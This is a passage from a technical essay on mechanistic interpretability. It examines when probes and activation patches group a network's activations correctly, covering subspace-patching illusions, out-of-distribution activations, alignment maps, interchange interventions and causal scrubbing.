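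Every observational group at the last token is now a single activation. Any other partition of the activations is a coarsening of this one, so the theorem's conclusion is trivially true. Running one experiment per observational group means running one per prompt, so the grouping doesn't reduce the number of experiments. The extension to many-valued outcomes in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) doesn't help, since it reduces its claim about causes to the original theorem.

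Both injectivity results treat activations as exact real numbers, but computers store them with limited precision. Researchers also have to treat nearly equal distributions as equal, which brings back both the groups with several members and the violations. For example, if we replaced the ones and zeros in the four-prompt table with probabilities close to 0.99 and 0.01, all slightly different, a tolerance of 0.02 would recover the same groups and the same mismatch.

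### Earlier positions, single heads and coarse readouts

At an earlier position, the activation depends only on the text up to that token. All prompts that begin with "The Louvre" have the same activation at "Louvre", so S(i) contains many prompts and P(Y | A = i) averages over their answers. For two different beginnings, the polynomial is zero for every γ only if all their continuations get the same answer. Otherwise, the two averages are equal only for particular prompt frequencies, and almost any change to γ makes them differ.

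Part of the guarantee therefore holds at earlier positions, but mostly because each activation ends up in its own group. This also requires γ to have no special structure, but experimenters often give equal weight to a small set of prompts. If each beginning has ten equally common continuations and there are two possible answers, the share of continuations whose answer is 1 can take only 11 values. Among any twelve beginnings, at least two must then have the same share, even though their activations may have different effects.

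Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem does not cover the output of a single attention head, which can be the same for several prompts. For example, in the first layer of a model without position information, reordering the earlier tokens leaves a head's output at the last position unchanged. The larger difference is that the context includes the residual streams from which the head computes its output, so any two ordinary runs with the same context must also have the same output from that head.

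Whether a low-dimensional readout merges different activations depends on the readout. In exact arithmetic, projecting a finite set of different activations onto a random direction almost never makes two of them equal, although it may bring them close enough for rounding to merge them. A readout with only a few values, such as a probe's predicted class, gives many activations the same value. Predicting from the class is straightforward, but setting it is ambiguous because activations in the same class may have different effects. Chalupka illustrates this with total cholesterol, the sum of a kind that promotes heart disease and a kind that prevents it. Lowering the total could help or harm, depending on which kind falls. Setting one coordinate to a given value and leaving the rest of the vector as context is a well-defined intervention, and S(i) is then the set of prompts with that value of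 the coordinate.

### Pairings that never occur in ordinary runs

When a common cause distorts a comparison, the usual remedy is to measure it and adjust for it. Applied to the context, the standard adjustment would be

P(Y = y | do(A = a)) = Σᵣ P(Y = y | A = a, R = r) · P(R = r)

To estimate the terms on the right from ordinary runs, we need runs in which a occurs together with each context r. Statisticians call this requirement overlap or positivity. In the four-prompt example, ordinary runs contain only 4 of the 16 pairings of activation and context. With 1,000 prompts that each have their own activation and context, they contain only 1,000 of the million pairings.

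*A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (Brulé, 2017) gives two models in which Z is a fair coin flip and X is a copy of Z. In the first model, Y = Z XOR X, and in the second, Y is always 0. The models differ only in the missing pairings, where X and Z are unequal. Ordinary data from the two models are identical, since Y is 0 in both whenever X equals Z. Setting X to 0 or 1 regardless of Z makes Y equal 1 half the time in the first model and never in the second.

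Brulé treats Z as unobserved. A researcher studying a network can record the whole context, but in this case that would not show what happens when X differs from Z. More runs would not help either. In the four-prompt example, the ordinary runs are compatible with any average effect of a₁ from 0.25 to 1, and with n equally common prompts the range is from 1/n to 1. A predictor trained on records of activations, contexts and answers could still estimate the missing cells, but its estimates would depend on assumptions such as smoothness, which the researcher cannot check with ordinary runs.

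Some pairings that look like patches are ordinary runs of other prompts. If two prompts differ only in their last token, their activations at all earlier positions are the same, so patching the last token's activation from the first prompt into the second reproduces the first prompt's run. Replacing one token's embedding before the first layer is also the same as running a different prompt. A researcher can observe these pairings by adding prompts to the dataset. The remaining pairings require a patch, because in later layers other positions may already contain information from the original token. The weights determine the output for every pairing, so after patching, a researcher only needs to run the rest of the network to find it.

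### Are trained networks random draws?

Statisticians and philosophers have long debated whether measure-zero exceptions to faithfulness can be ignored. Faithfulness is the assumption that causally connected variables are statistically dependent unless the structure of the causal graph makes them independent. The XOR network violates this assumption because A affects Y but does not predict Y.

In the standard counterexample to faithfulness, two causal paths cancel. Marx and colleagues describe the case of birth control pills, which can cause thrombosis directly but also prevent pregnancy, another cause of thrombosis. If the two effects were exactly equal and opposite, taking the pill would be uncorrelated with thrombosis. The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation has measure zero among the possible strengths of the effects.

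Weinberger (2017), in *Faithfulness, Coordination and Causal Coincidences*, compares this to an infinitely thin dart hitting a particular line on a dartboard. The line's lack of area does not by itself make a hit improbable, since the probability also depends on how someone throws the dart. Weinberger adds that it is unclear what a probability over these strengths means, because they are fixed for any given population. The paper therefore treats each strength as depending on a variable outside the original model. If something coordinates the strengths, then their cancellation is not a coincidence. For example, a city might improve its roads and hire just enough police to offset the deaths from faster driving.

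In a neural network, the random draw is of the initial weights, which training then changes, and not of α and β. The network is deterministic whatever its weights are, so no draw of weights gives a point in the interior of the cube, where the theorem's guarantee holds.

Violations for top answers have positive measure in the space of weights. If some setting of the weights produces the four-prompt table with no exact tie for the highest score in any cell, a small enough change to the weights moves every score only slightly and leaves all sixteen answers the same. The partitions still split each other's groups, so the violation occupies a region with positive volume, and a Gaussian draw has a positive chance of landing in it. The injectivity theorem gives a stronger guarantee because its exceptions have measure zero in the space from which the weights are actually drawn.

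Training could still make coarsening more common. If a network learns one representation of "Paris" and uses it in the same way in many prompts, the activations that contain it may be interchangeable. But this depends on what the network learned, so researchers would have to test it. An ordinary training loss depends on the outputs of ordinary runs, so it does not directly constrain what the network does with pairings that don't occur in those runs.

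Weinberger also argues that many coordinated cancellations stop being violations once the model includes whatever coordinates them. If the city could have hired a different number of police, better roads and traffic deaths would be correlated across the possible decisions. For networks, this would mean comparing many networks with different weights, and ties between two activations might disappear. But a researcher who wants to explain one trained network has only one set of weights to study.

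### Control systems

Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, argues that a common class of systems violates faithfulness however their parameters vary. These are control systems, such as a thermostat that keeps a room at a steady temperature. Kennaway's simplest example follows two equations:

rate of change of the controller's output = k · (target − controlled variable)

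controlled variable = controller's output + disturbance

In the thermostat's case, the output is the heating, the controlled variable is the room's temperature and the disturbance is the weather. Kennaway simulated the equations for 1,000 seconds with k = 100, a constant target and a slowly varying disturbance:

| Pair | Direct causal link? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Output and controlled variable | Yes | 0.002 |
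| Disturbance and controlled variable | Yes | 0.043 |
| Output and disturbance | No | −0.999 |

Kennaway treats correlations below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero in these simulations. The disturbance affects the output only through the controlled variable, yet neither the disturbance nor the output is correlated with that variable. This pattern persists when the parameters change slightly, because a controller's purpose is to cancel disturbances as they arise.

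Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, accepts that such violations are widespread and that the measure-zero defence does not apply to them, but argues that they do little harm if researchers choose the right time scale. Weinberger's example is the Watt governor, which regulates a steam engine by reducing the steam when the engine speeds up. A brief change in workload alters the engine's speed for a moment but not in the long run. A short-run model should include this influence, but a long-run model can leave it out because the brief change is not a cause of the speed at that scale.

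Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, adds that such mechanisms do not hold the regulated variable constant. This fits the governor, whose speed has to change before the steam supply can respond.

The reply about time scales works better for self-repair than for the XOR network. Complete self-repair leaves the final output unchanged, so the causal partition for that output correctly groups a component's usual activation with its replacement. In the XOR network, no later component corrects the mismatch, so the patch changes the final output, and choosing another time scale would not remove that effect.

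Weinberger's 2023 paper also mentions failures that come from deterministic relationships, and considers them the least worrying kind because a modeller will probably notice such relationships in the data. With a neural network, researchers know from the start that the activation is a function of the input. They therefore know not to rely on the theorem, but they cannot infer from this how the network would behave under pairings of input and activation that never occur in ordinary runs.

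## Can patching itself draw the wrong groups?

Patching an activation into a run shows how the network actually responds to that activation in that context. But the two may never occur together in ordinary runs, so the response may reveal little about how the network normally reaches its answers.

Patching only a subspace adds a second problem, because there might be no input that produces the resulting vector. If a researcher replaces one direction within an activation, the new vector combines part of one activation with the rest of another. Replacing the whole activation avoids this, since some input did produce the replacement.

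### A direction made of two unused parts

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a subspace patch can change a network's output through a direction the network does not normally use. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, (p, q). Coordinate p is causally disconnected, meaning that it differs between prompts but does not affect later computations. Coordinate q is dormant, meaning that it could change the output but is always 0 in ordinary runs.

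Let the source activation be (1, 0) and the destination activation (−1, 0). The researcher patches along v = (1, 1)/√2, a direction of length 1 that mixes the two coordinates:

patched activation = destination + (v · source − v · destination) v

The two dot products are 1/√2 and −1/√2, so their difference is √2 and the patched activation is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1). The dormant coordinate is now 1, which can change the output. Patching either coordinate alone, or the whole activation, leaves it at 0:

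| Patch | Resulting activation | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate only | (1, 0) | None |
| Second coordinate only | (−1, 0) | None |
| Direction v | (0, 1) | Possible change |
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | None |

The direction perpendicular to v, w = (1, −1)/√2, helps to explain this. For any activation a,

q = (v · a − w · a) / √2

In ordinary runs the two dot products are always equal, so q is 0. Patching along v changes one but not the other, and later layers respond to the mismatch, much as the XOR network did. All ordinary activations form one causal group if the site is the whole activation, but they can fall into several groups if the site is only the component along v.

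Makelov and colleagues also built a small network in which a misleading patch and a genuine one give the same output. The network turns an input x into three hidden numbers, h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Suppose the destination input is 1 and the source input is 5. The genuine patch replaces h₃, which carries the input to the output, and changes the output from 1 to 5. The misleading patch, along (1, 1, 0)/√2, changes the hidden numbers from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), which also gives an output of 5.

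### A misleading direction in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in a real model, GPT-2 small, using the task about Mary and John. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the heads that pass on the position of the repeated name and the name movers. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. Its hidden layer has 3,072 numbers and writes to a residual stream of 768, so at least 2,304 independent directions in the hidden layer are disconnected.

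They found two directions with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction that changes the output in a chosen way when patched. One direction was in the MLP's hidden layer and the other was in the residual stream after layer 8. They then patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the names, using names and sentence templates absent from the training data. The first column of results shows the average reduction in the score difference between the two names. A figure above 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

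| Patch at the last token | Score difference removed (%) | Answers flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP hidden layer | −8 | 0.0 |
| MLP direction | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Residual stream direction without its disconnected part | 127.5 | 63.1 |

Patching the whole hidden layer slightly strengthened the correct answer, but patching one direction within it removed almost half of the score difference. Most of that effect disappeared when the direction's disconnected part was removed, as the two-coordinate example predicts. The residual stream direction kept most of its effect in the same test, where the disconnected part was the part that the name movers' queries cannot read. Makelov and colleagues still found an effective direction in the MLP after replacing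 its weights with random ones.

They found a similar pattern for facts in GPT2-XL, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. Patching a trained direction changed the model's answer, but the effect vanished when they removed the direction's disconnected part. Patching the whole MLP activation had almost no effect. They also showed that some methods for editing facts in a model's weights are nearly equivalent to changing one such direction. This may explain why earlier researchers could edit a fact at layers that did not seem to store it.

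### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues called this effect an interpretability illusion. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reproduced the contrast between the two sites, flipping 4% of answers at the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. But they rejected the name, arguing that ordinary activations usually vary partly along directions that later layers ignore, so even a genuine direction can have a disconnected part.

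Their example is h₃ in the small network. Removing the disconnected part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this shorter vector changes the output from 1 to only 1.8. Only 20% of the direction's effect remains, so the test would reject a direction that Makelov and colleagues considered genuine.

The 20% figure depends on the vector's length. Makelov and colleagues rescale the remaining part to length 1, and patching along the rescaled vector gives the full output of 5. But the misleading direction then passes too, because this network's output depends only on the direction (0, 2, 1), and removing the disconnected part of any direction leaves a multiple of (0, 2, 1). Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the genuine one does. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling. It is more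 informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output depends on up to 768 independent directions.

Wu and colleagues also regarded flipping 4% of answers as a failure to find any relevant structure. They warned that the score difference can fall by half with no change in behaviour, for instance if the probability of the correct name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. The warning is fair, but GPT-2's average score difference on this task is about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1, so removing almost half of it is a considerable change. Makelov and colleagues add that several components usually contribute to the same signal, so a component can matter even if it can't flip the answer by itself.

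The reply's criticism of the experiments on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to produce the source prompt's answer, and it would probably fail on other facts. So these experiments are weak evidence about directions trained on many examples.

The two sides agree on most of the measurements. Whether a patch activates a dormant direction matters to a researcher who wants to know how GPT-2 normally predicts the name, but it may not matter to one who wants to control the output.

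### Activations that no input produces

Subspace patches often create unnatural activations even when no direction is dormant. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric proof. Suppose a class's ordinary activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin. A patch that takes the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) produces (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the disc. Unless the ordinary region is a box aligned with the coordinates, some patch of this kind produces an activation outside it.

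Grant and colleagues then tested three common methods: adding a difference in means, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and a version of DAS. All three moved activations away from their ordinary distribution. This shift is harmless for many purposes if later layers ignore it, but sometimes it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive in ordinary runs.

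Their example of a hidden pathway has activations of four numbers, (a, b, c, d), and three units, each of which outputs 0 if its formula is negative:

- unit 1: 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5
- unit 2: b − 0.5
- unit 3: a + b − c − d

The network chooses class A if the sum of the units' outputs is positive. Class A's ordinary activations are (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates unit 1, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates unit 2. Class B's are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate no units. Unit 3 is therefore inactive in every ordinary run.

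The difference between the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the two class B activations gives:

| Original | After adding the difference | Active unit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 3 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 1 | 0.25 |

Both edits change the answer to class A, as intended, but the first does so only through the hidden pathway. Someone looking only at the answers would judge the edits equally successful.

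The side effects may also appear only in certain contexts. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third class, C, and a context value that favours it. The first edited activation gives class A when this value is below 0.75 but class C when it is higher. No ordinary activation gives class C for values below 1. Tests on prompts with low context values would therefore miss the problem.

### Planting hidden pathways

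In an ordinary model, researchers don't know which successful patches used a hidden pathway. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) therefore planted such pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each set of 24 planted units responded only to values beyond any the test prompts produced, so the models' ordinary answers stayed the same. A patch that succeeded with the units on and failed with them off had worked through the planted pathway.

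DAS found these pathways easily on a task of choosing "he" or "she". There, 81% to 100% of its successes came mainly from the planted units, except with one type of pathway that kept every neuron within its usual range. On a task of choosing "is" or "are", where the models' own signal was stronger, the share was 0.2% to 7% in GPT-2 and 17% to 76% in the larger models.

On the pronoun task, two common measures of distance from ordinary activations did worse than chance at identifying misleading patches, scoring 0.21 to 0.46 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Successes through planted pathways tended to be closer to ordinary activations than genuine successes were, the opposite of what we might expect. Liu and Chen suggest that the planted pathways let small changes in activations alter the answer, while genuine successes often need larger ones.

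Their own test restricts each MLP neuron in the layers after the patch to the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the score difference disappears. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their ranges. When only the combination of neuron values was unusual, it scored 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models.

Liu and Chen then applied the test to unmodified models. At most 0.8% of the successful patches from standard methods depended heavily on out-of-range neurons. The exception, in Qwen2.5-7B, was a restricted form of DAS that could not use the direction ordinary DAS had found or the main directions in which activations vary. With one main direction excluded, 49 of its 154 successes on the verb task depended on out-of-range neurons. In Pythia-6.9B, none of 2,232 such successes did.

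These results suggest that hidden pathways rarely explain ordinary patching successes. In models with planted pathways, however, the test caught at most 2.6% of the misleading successes that involved only unusual combinations, compared with 80% to 94% of those that involved out-of-range neurons. Liu and Chen also patched the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expected fewer problems, so these low rates are weak evidence about patches inside an MLP's hidden layer.

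### Keeping patched activations natural

One remedy is to penalise unnatural activations while searching for a direction to patch. Liu and Chen tried this in GPT-2, adding a penalty when later MLP activations moved away from those in ordinary runs with the intended answer. These are the results on the pronoun task for the three types of pathway that push neurons outside their ranges:

| Search | Penalty | Patches that succeeded (%) | Successes mainly through planted units (%) |
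|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DAS | No | 94–98 | 98.5–100 |
| Ordinary DAS | Yes | 87–89 | 4.5–4.7 |
| Restricted DAS | No | 34.5–66 | 100 |
| Restricted DAS | Yes | 17–41 | 92–100 |

The penalty made ordinary DAS use the model's own computation, but also made it slightly less successful. The penalty did not help much when DAS could not use the directions that carry the genuine signal. Liu and Chen tested it only on GPT-2.

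Grant and colleagues instead penalise the distance between the patched activation and the average of ordinary activations that have the intended properties. On an artificial task with ten classes, training on this penalty alone gave a divergence of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS, and accuracy stayed above 99%. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, adding a small penalty to DAS also reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. They caution that smaller divergence makes hidden pathways less likely but does not rule them out.

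An average of ordinary activations may be unnatural. In the example with three units, the average of the two class A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). No input produces this average, and its sum is 0, so the network does not assign it to class A.

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, try to match an edit to the model by using the gradient of the model's output. To change a subject from singular to plural, for example, their method moves the activation in the direction that most raises the score for "are" relative to "is". On two grammar benchmarks, it outperformed earlier methods on a measure that combines changing the intended property with preserving others.

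That measure does not test whether the activations stay natural. At the last layer, the direction is the difference between the two words' output weights, so adding it favours "are" whether or not the model represents grammatical number, and success there is only weak evidence that the model uses number. Khorasani and colleagues encountered unnatural activations when they extended the method to editing text. Feeding the model weighted averages of token embeddings quickly ruined its fluency, even without an edit, so they used those averages only to compute gradients.

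### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

A flexible search can also find structure that comes from the search itself. Researchers studying causal abstraction propose an algorithm with intermediate variables and look for those variables in a network's activations. They use an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites each activation as separate parts, one for each variable. They replace one part with the corresponding part from another prompt's activation, convert the result back into an activation, and check whether the network's answer matches the algorithm's answer when that variable changes. The share of matches is called interchange intervention accuracy.

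DAS normally uses linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task fits any network perfectly under five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs have different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activation produces each possible output.
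4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network already solves the task.

Roughly, the second condition lets the map recover the whole input from an activation, and the third lets it map to an activation that produces whatever answer the algorithm requires. The map itself can therefore carry out the algorithm's computation.

Their experiments show that researchers can train such maps in practice, even when the fifth condition fails. On a version of the task about Mary and John, nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, even though these models could not do the task. On a smaller network with random weights, the most complex map exceeded 80% on a task that asks whether two comparisons give the same result. In the trained version of that network, linear maps did much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, but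 nonlinear maps were almost perfect at every layer. A conclusion about where the network stores a variable would therefore depend on the type of map.

The map's accuracy was low when the test sentences for the name task used names absent from training. Testing on new material can therefore rule out some of these maps, and the theorem does not guarantee that they will generalise. Sutter and colleagues compare the problem to the older problem of powerful probes that learn a task themselves. They found that linear maps followed the Pythia model's own performance more closely during training, but they had no formal reason to prefer linear maps.

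The causal partition doesn't require training a map. Once the researcher fixes the site, the output and the prompts, the network determines the groups. Training an alignment map in effect selects the site, and a very flexible map can be fitted so that the site matches the algorithm.

### An average over a set of prompts

The causal partition does depend on the prompts, because it averages each activation's effect over their contexts. Suppose a researcher patches activations a and a′ into the same 100 prompts. Each makes the model refuse 60 of them, but only 40 prompts are on both lists:

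| Prompts | With a | With a′ |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Refuses | Refuses |
| 20 | Refuses | Complies |
| 20 | Complies | Refuses |
| 20 | Complies | Complies |

The activations a and a′ both give a refusal rate of 60%, so they belong to the same causal group. But replacing one with the other changes the model's answer on 40 prompts. If the researcher leaves out the 20 prompts in the third row, the rates become 75% and 50%, and the two activations fall into different groups even though the network hasn't changed.

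Joshi and colleagues use the distinction between interventions and counterfactuals to describe what such an experiment supports. For a set of components S, patching can establish that

average of P(y | do(S = s), x) ≠ average of P(y | x)

where s is the patched value and both averages are over the tested prompts x. This means that the patch changes the model's behaviour on average over those prompts. It does not follow that the patch changes the answer to each prompt, or that it would have the same average effect on a different set. A refusal rate that rises from 20% to 60%, for example, is compatible with some prompts changing from refusal to compliance.

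The claim that a particular jailbreak would have failed with a different activation is a counterfactual about one prompt. Joshi and colleagues consider such claims largely unverifiable without additional controls, partly because the researcher has to specify what stays fixed. But in a deterministic network, she can rerun the same prompt with a specified patch and see whether the model refuses. She already has these individual results from computing the average, and reporting them would show whether the effect is consistent across the tested prompts. A refusal on the rerun doesn't show that the same patch would stop a new jailbreak.

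## How should probes and patches be combined in one experiment?

A probe can sort thousands of stored activations into groups with little compute, while each patch tests one activation in one context. One way to combine them is to group activations with a probe trained on the network's own answers, patch one activation from each group into many prompts, assign its effect to the rest of the group, and merge groups that have the same effect. Chalupka and colleagues do something similar for images in their Algorithm 1, described earlier.

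Assigning one activation's effect to its whole group is the unsafe step, because the causal coarsening theorem's guarantee does not carry over to deterministic networks. A researcher can repair it by patching several randomly chosen activations from each group. If a share f of a large group has a different effect from the rest, the chance that m random activations include at least one of these exceptions is

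1 − (1 − f)^m

If 10% of the group are exceptions, a test of five activations will include at least one exception 41% of the time, and a test of 29 will include at least one 95% of the time.

Each of these activations needs many destination prompts. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives a standard bound on how many:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the margin of error and δ is the chance of exceeding it. A margin of 0.05 with a 5% chance of error requires 738 prompts per activation, or 42,804 patched runs for 29 activations from each of two groups. With 58 activations, a few estimates could fall outside the margin by chance and look like exceptions. Dividing δ by 58 corrects for this but requires 1,550 prompts per activation. The bound assumes the worst case. Methods that adapt to the observed variation needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs in Asiaee's experiments.

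If the measured effects don't match the probe's groups, the researcher can retrain the probe on those effects to get new groups, then test the new groups on activations she has not used yet.

### Interchange interventions

Two activations can have the same average effect and still change many individual answers, as in the earlier refusal example. A stricter test swaps activations between pairs of inputs and checks each answer. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, do this with interchange interventions, which are patches whose results a proposed algorithm predicts in advance. They illustrate the method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z:

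1. Propose an algorithm. The network might first compute s = x + y and then add z.
2. Choose a site that might hold s.
3. Run the network on (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), and put the site's activation from the second run into the first.
4. Make the same change in the algorithm. Now s is 9, so the answer should be 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6.
5. Repeat with many pairs and count how often the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

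The algorithm groups the site's activations by the value of s. Swapping the activation for (1, 2, 3) with the one for (2, 1, 5) should change neither answer, because s is 3 for both.

The usual score is again interchange intervention accuracy, but a site with no effect on the answer can score well. If the algorithm predicts no change for 80% of the swaps, such a site scores 80%. Geiger and colleagues therefore also identified the swaps for which the algorithm predicts a different answer.

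They tested the method on two networks that judged whether one sentence follows from another, a version of BERT with 88.5% accuracy and a recurrent network with 46.3%. For each variable in their algorithm, such as the relation between the two sentences' object phrases, they took 1,000 examples and tried all one million ordered pairs at each candidate site. They then looked for the largest set of examples in which every pair passed in both directions. They required every pair to pass because passing is not an equivalence relation. Example i may pass with j, and j with k, while i fails with k. BERT had sizeable sets for almost every variable, and the recurrent network had much smaller ones. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) had earlier reported sets of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples in BERT, at the most promising of 36 sites.

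Geiger and colleagues also trained probes at the same sites in BERT. The probes could decode the relation between the object phrases at nearly all of them, and measuring selectivity instead of accuracy gave a similar result. But the swaps matched the algorithm well at only a few of these sites.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, which Chan and colleagues published in 2022, describes a way to make many swaps in a single run. Suppose that a network checks whether either of the first two numbers in a list is above 3, and that a researcher believes one part of it checks the first number and another part checks the second. The test works as follows:

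1. Choose a random reference input, such as (5, 6, 7).
2. Start at the output and work backwards. For the part that supposedly checks the first number, choose a random input that gives the same result, such as (8, 0, 4), and compute the part's activation from that input.
3. For any part that supposedly doesn't matter, use a random input of any kind.
4. Apply the same rules to earlier parts of the network until every path reaches an input.
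5. Repeat with many reference inputs and measure the network's average loss.

The score compares this loss with the normal loss and with the loss when the labels are shuffled:

performance recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_normal)

Redwood Research tested three claims about a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The first claim was about which heads matter, the second was about how two of those heads work, and the third was about how the third head works. Testing the first and second claims together recovered 88% of performance, and testing the first and third together recovered 84%. Testing all three recovered 72%, with up to 51 different inputs in one run. A simple explanation of induction heads recovered only 35%, but an expanded explanation that included more routes for information recovered 86%.

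Causal scrubbing only swaps activations that the hypothesis treats as interchangeable. If a researcher puts every input in its own group, each activation can only be replaced by itself, and the hypothesis scores 100%. A high score is therefore evidence that the groups are not too coarse, but they could still be too fine. Redwood Research also warns that the method can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, since both produce the same groups. A hypothesis can even score higher because it is incomplete, for example if it omits heads that lower the model's score for the correct answer.

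One of causal scrubbing's authors later wrote that few researchers had built on it, partly because it is awkward to implement and makes explanations look bad. Papers still refer to it, however. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that its circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing, and instead uses an easier test that replaces activations with averages. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) credits causal scrubbing with making it common to replace activations with those from other inputs.

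### Swaps within and between groups

To find groups that are too fine as well as groups that are too coarse, a researcher needs swaps of both kinds. Suppose a language model reads a city's name and then a question about the city. A probe on the activation at the name's last token sorts the cities into European and Asian ones. For pairs of prompts that ask the same question about different cities, the researcher replaces one city's activation with the other's and counts how often the answer changes. These counts are invented, with 200 swaps behind each number:

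| Question | Changes within a continent | Changes between continents | The probe's groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which continent is it in? | 4 | 193 | Match the causal groups |
| Is it a city or a river? | 1 | 2 | Are too fine |
| Which country is it in? | 181 | 197 | Are too coarse |
| Is it on the coast? | 98 | 103 | Cross the causal groups |

For the continent question, activations within each group are nearly interchangeable, and the two groups have different effects. But this does not show that the model uses the probe's direction. The swap also transfers information about which city it is, and later layers might compute the continent from that. To test the direction, the researcher would have to swap only the component along it and compare the effect with that of swapping components along random directions.

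When the task is only to classify the name as a city or a river, the researcher can merge the groups, no matter how accurately the probe separates them. A failed patch would produce the same counts, for instance if the model had already copied the city's name to later tokens. That is unlikely here, since swaps at the same site changed the answers about continents.

To answer the country question, the researcher should split the groups by country and repeat the test. Otherwise, Algorithm 1 might test only Paris and then assign the effect "France" to every European city.

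For the coast question, the probe's two groups separate some activations that have the same effect and combine others that have different effects. Merging the groups would not help, and splitting them would still leave coastal cities on the two continents in separate groups, so the researcher needs a different label. The earlier four-prompt example has the same problem. Two of the four possible swaps within its observational groups change the answer, and five of the eight swaps between them do not.

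If a patch leaves the answer unchanged in one run, that is weak evidence that the two activations belong in the same group, because the context may produce that answer regardless of the activation. The researcher should therefore use many destination prompts. She can estimate how often patching itself disturbs the answer by swapping activations between two prompts about the same city. If the 200 swaps reuse only 20 cities, they provide less evidence than 200 independent swaps would.

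### Recent studies that combine the two

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) used probes and patches to study how Olmo-3-7B-Instruct adds numbers. The probes predicted whether a column receives a carry from the column to its right. At the prompt's last token, they were right 71.1% of the time for an early version of the model and 73.8% for the final version, compared with 57.3% for always choosing the more common answer.

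For the swaps, Dalton chose pairs of problems in which changing the carry should change only one digit of the answer. On 64 new pairs, distributed alignment search, which learns what part of an activation to swap, produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases for the early version and 12.5% for the final one. Replacing the activations of eight whole tokens at layer 27 never produced the predicted answer. Pushing activations along the probe's direction favoured that answer no more than pushing them equally far along random directions.

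The failed patches are limited evidence that the model doesn't use the information. Dalton patched the eight tokens in the model's written reasoning, but two thirds of the way through that reasoning the probes were right only 57.2% and 60.8% of the time, so there may have been little for them to detect near the patched tokens. The reasoning may also state the carry in words, which the model could still use at later tokens after the patch. Dalton acknowledges that the failures might come from the choice of site or from a carry representation spread over many tokens.

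Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, reverse the order by using swaps to form groups and then training a classifier to recognise them. Their groups are sets of inputs for which a proposed algorithm correctly predicts the results of swaps, so they differ from causal groups. In one experiment, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten short statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered a question about one of them. The proposed algorithm finds the right statement by its position in the list.

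Only 24% of input pairs passed in both directions. The inputs that passed when paired with one another mostly contained questions about the first three statements or the last one. Interchange intervention accuracy was 90% on inputs selected by these positions and 98% on inputs selected by a classifier trained on sparse autoencoder features. The algorithm therefore describes the model well for some positions and poorly for others, a difference that would not show in a single average.

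Another of their results shows why swaps between groups matter. In Llama-3.1-8B, they tested a subspace meant to hold the language spoken in a city. Its accuracy was 14.3% overall, but about 98% when both cities were English-speaking or both were Spanish-speaking. Swapping two cities that share a language should not change the model's answer, so a subspace with no effect would also score high, and the 98% is little evidence that this one carries the language.

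Researchers still regularly use interchange interventions. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) applies them to pronouns, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies them to Llama's reasoning about concepts that repeat in a cycle. Barez and colleagues list interchange interventions and causal scrubbing as the two popular ways to validate causal claims about a network's internals.

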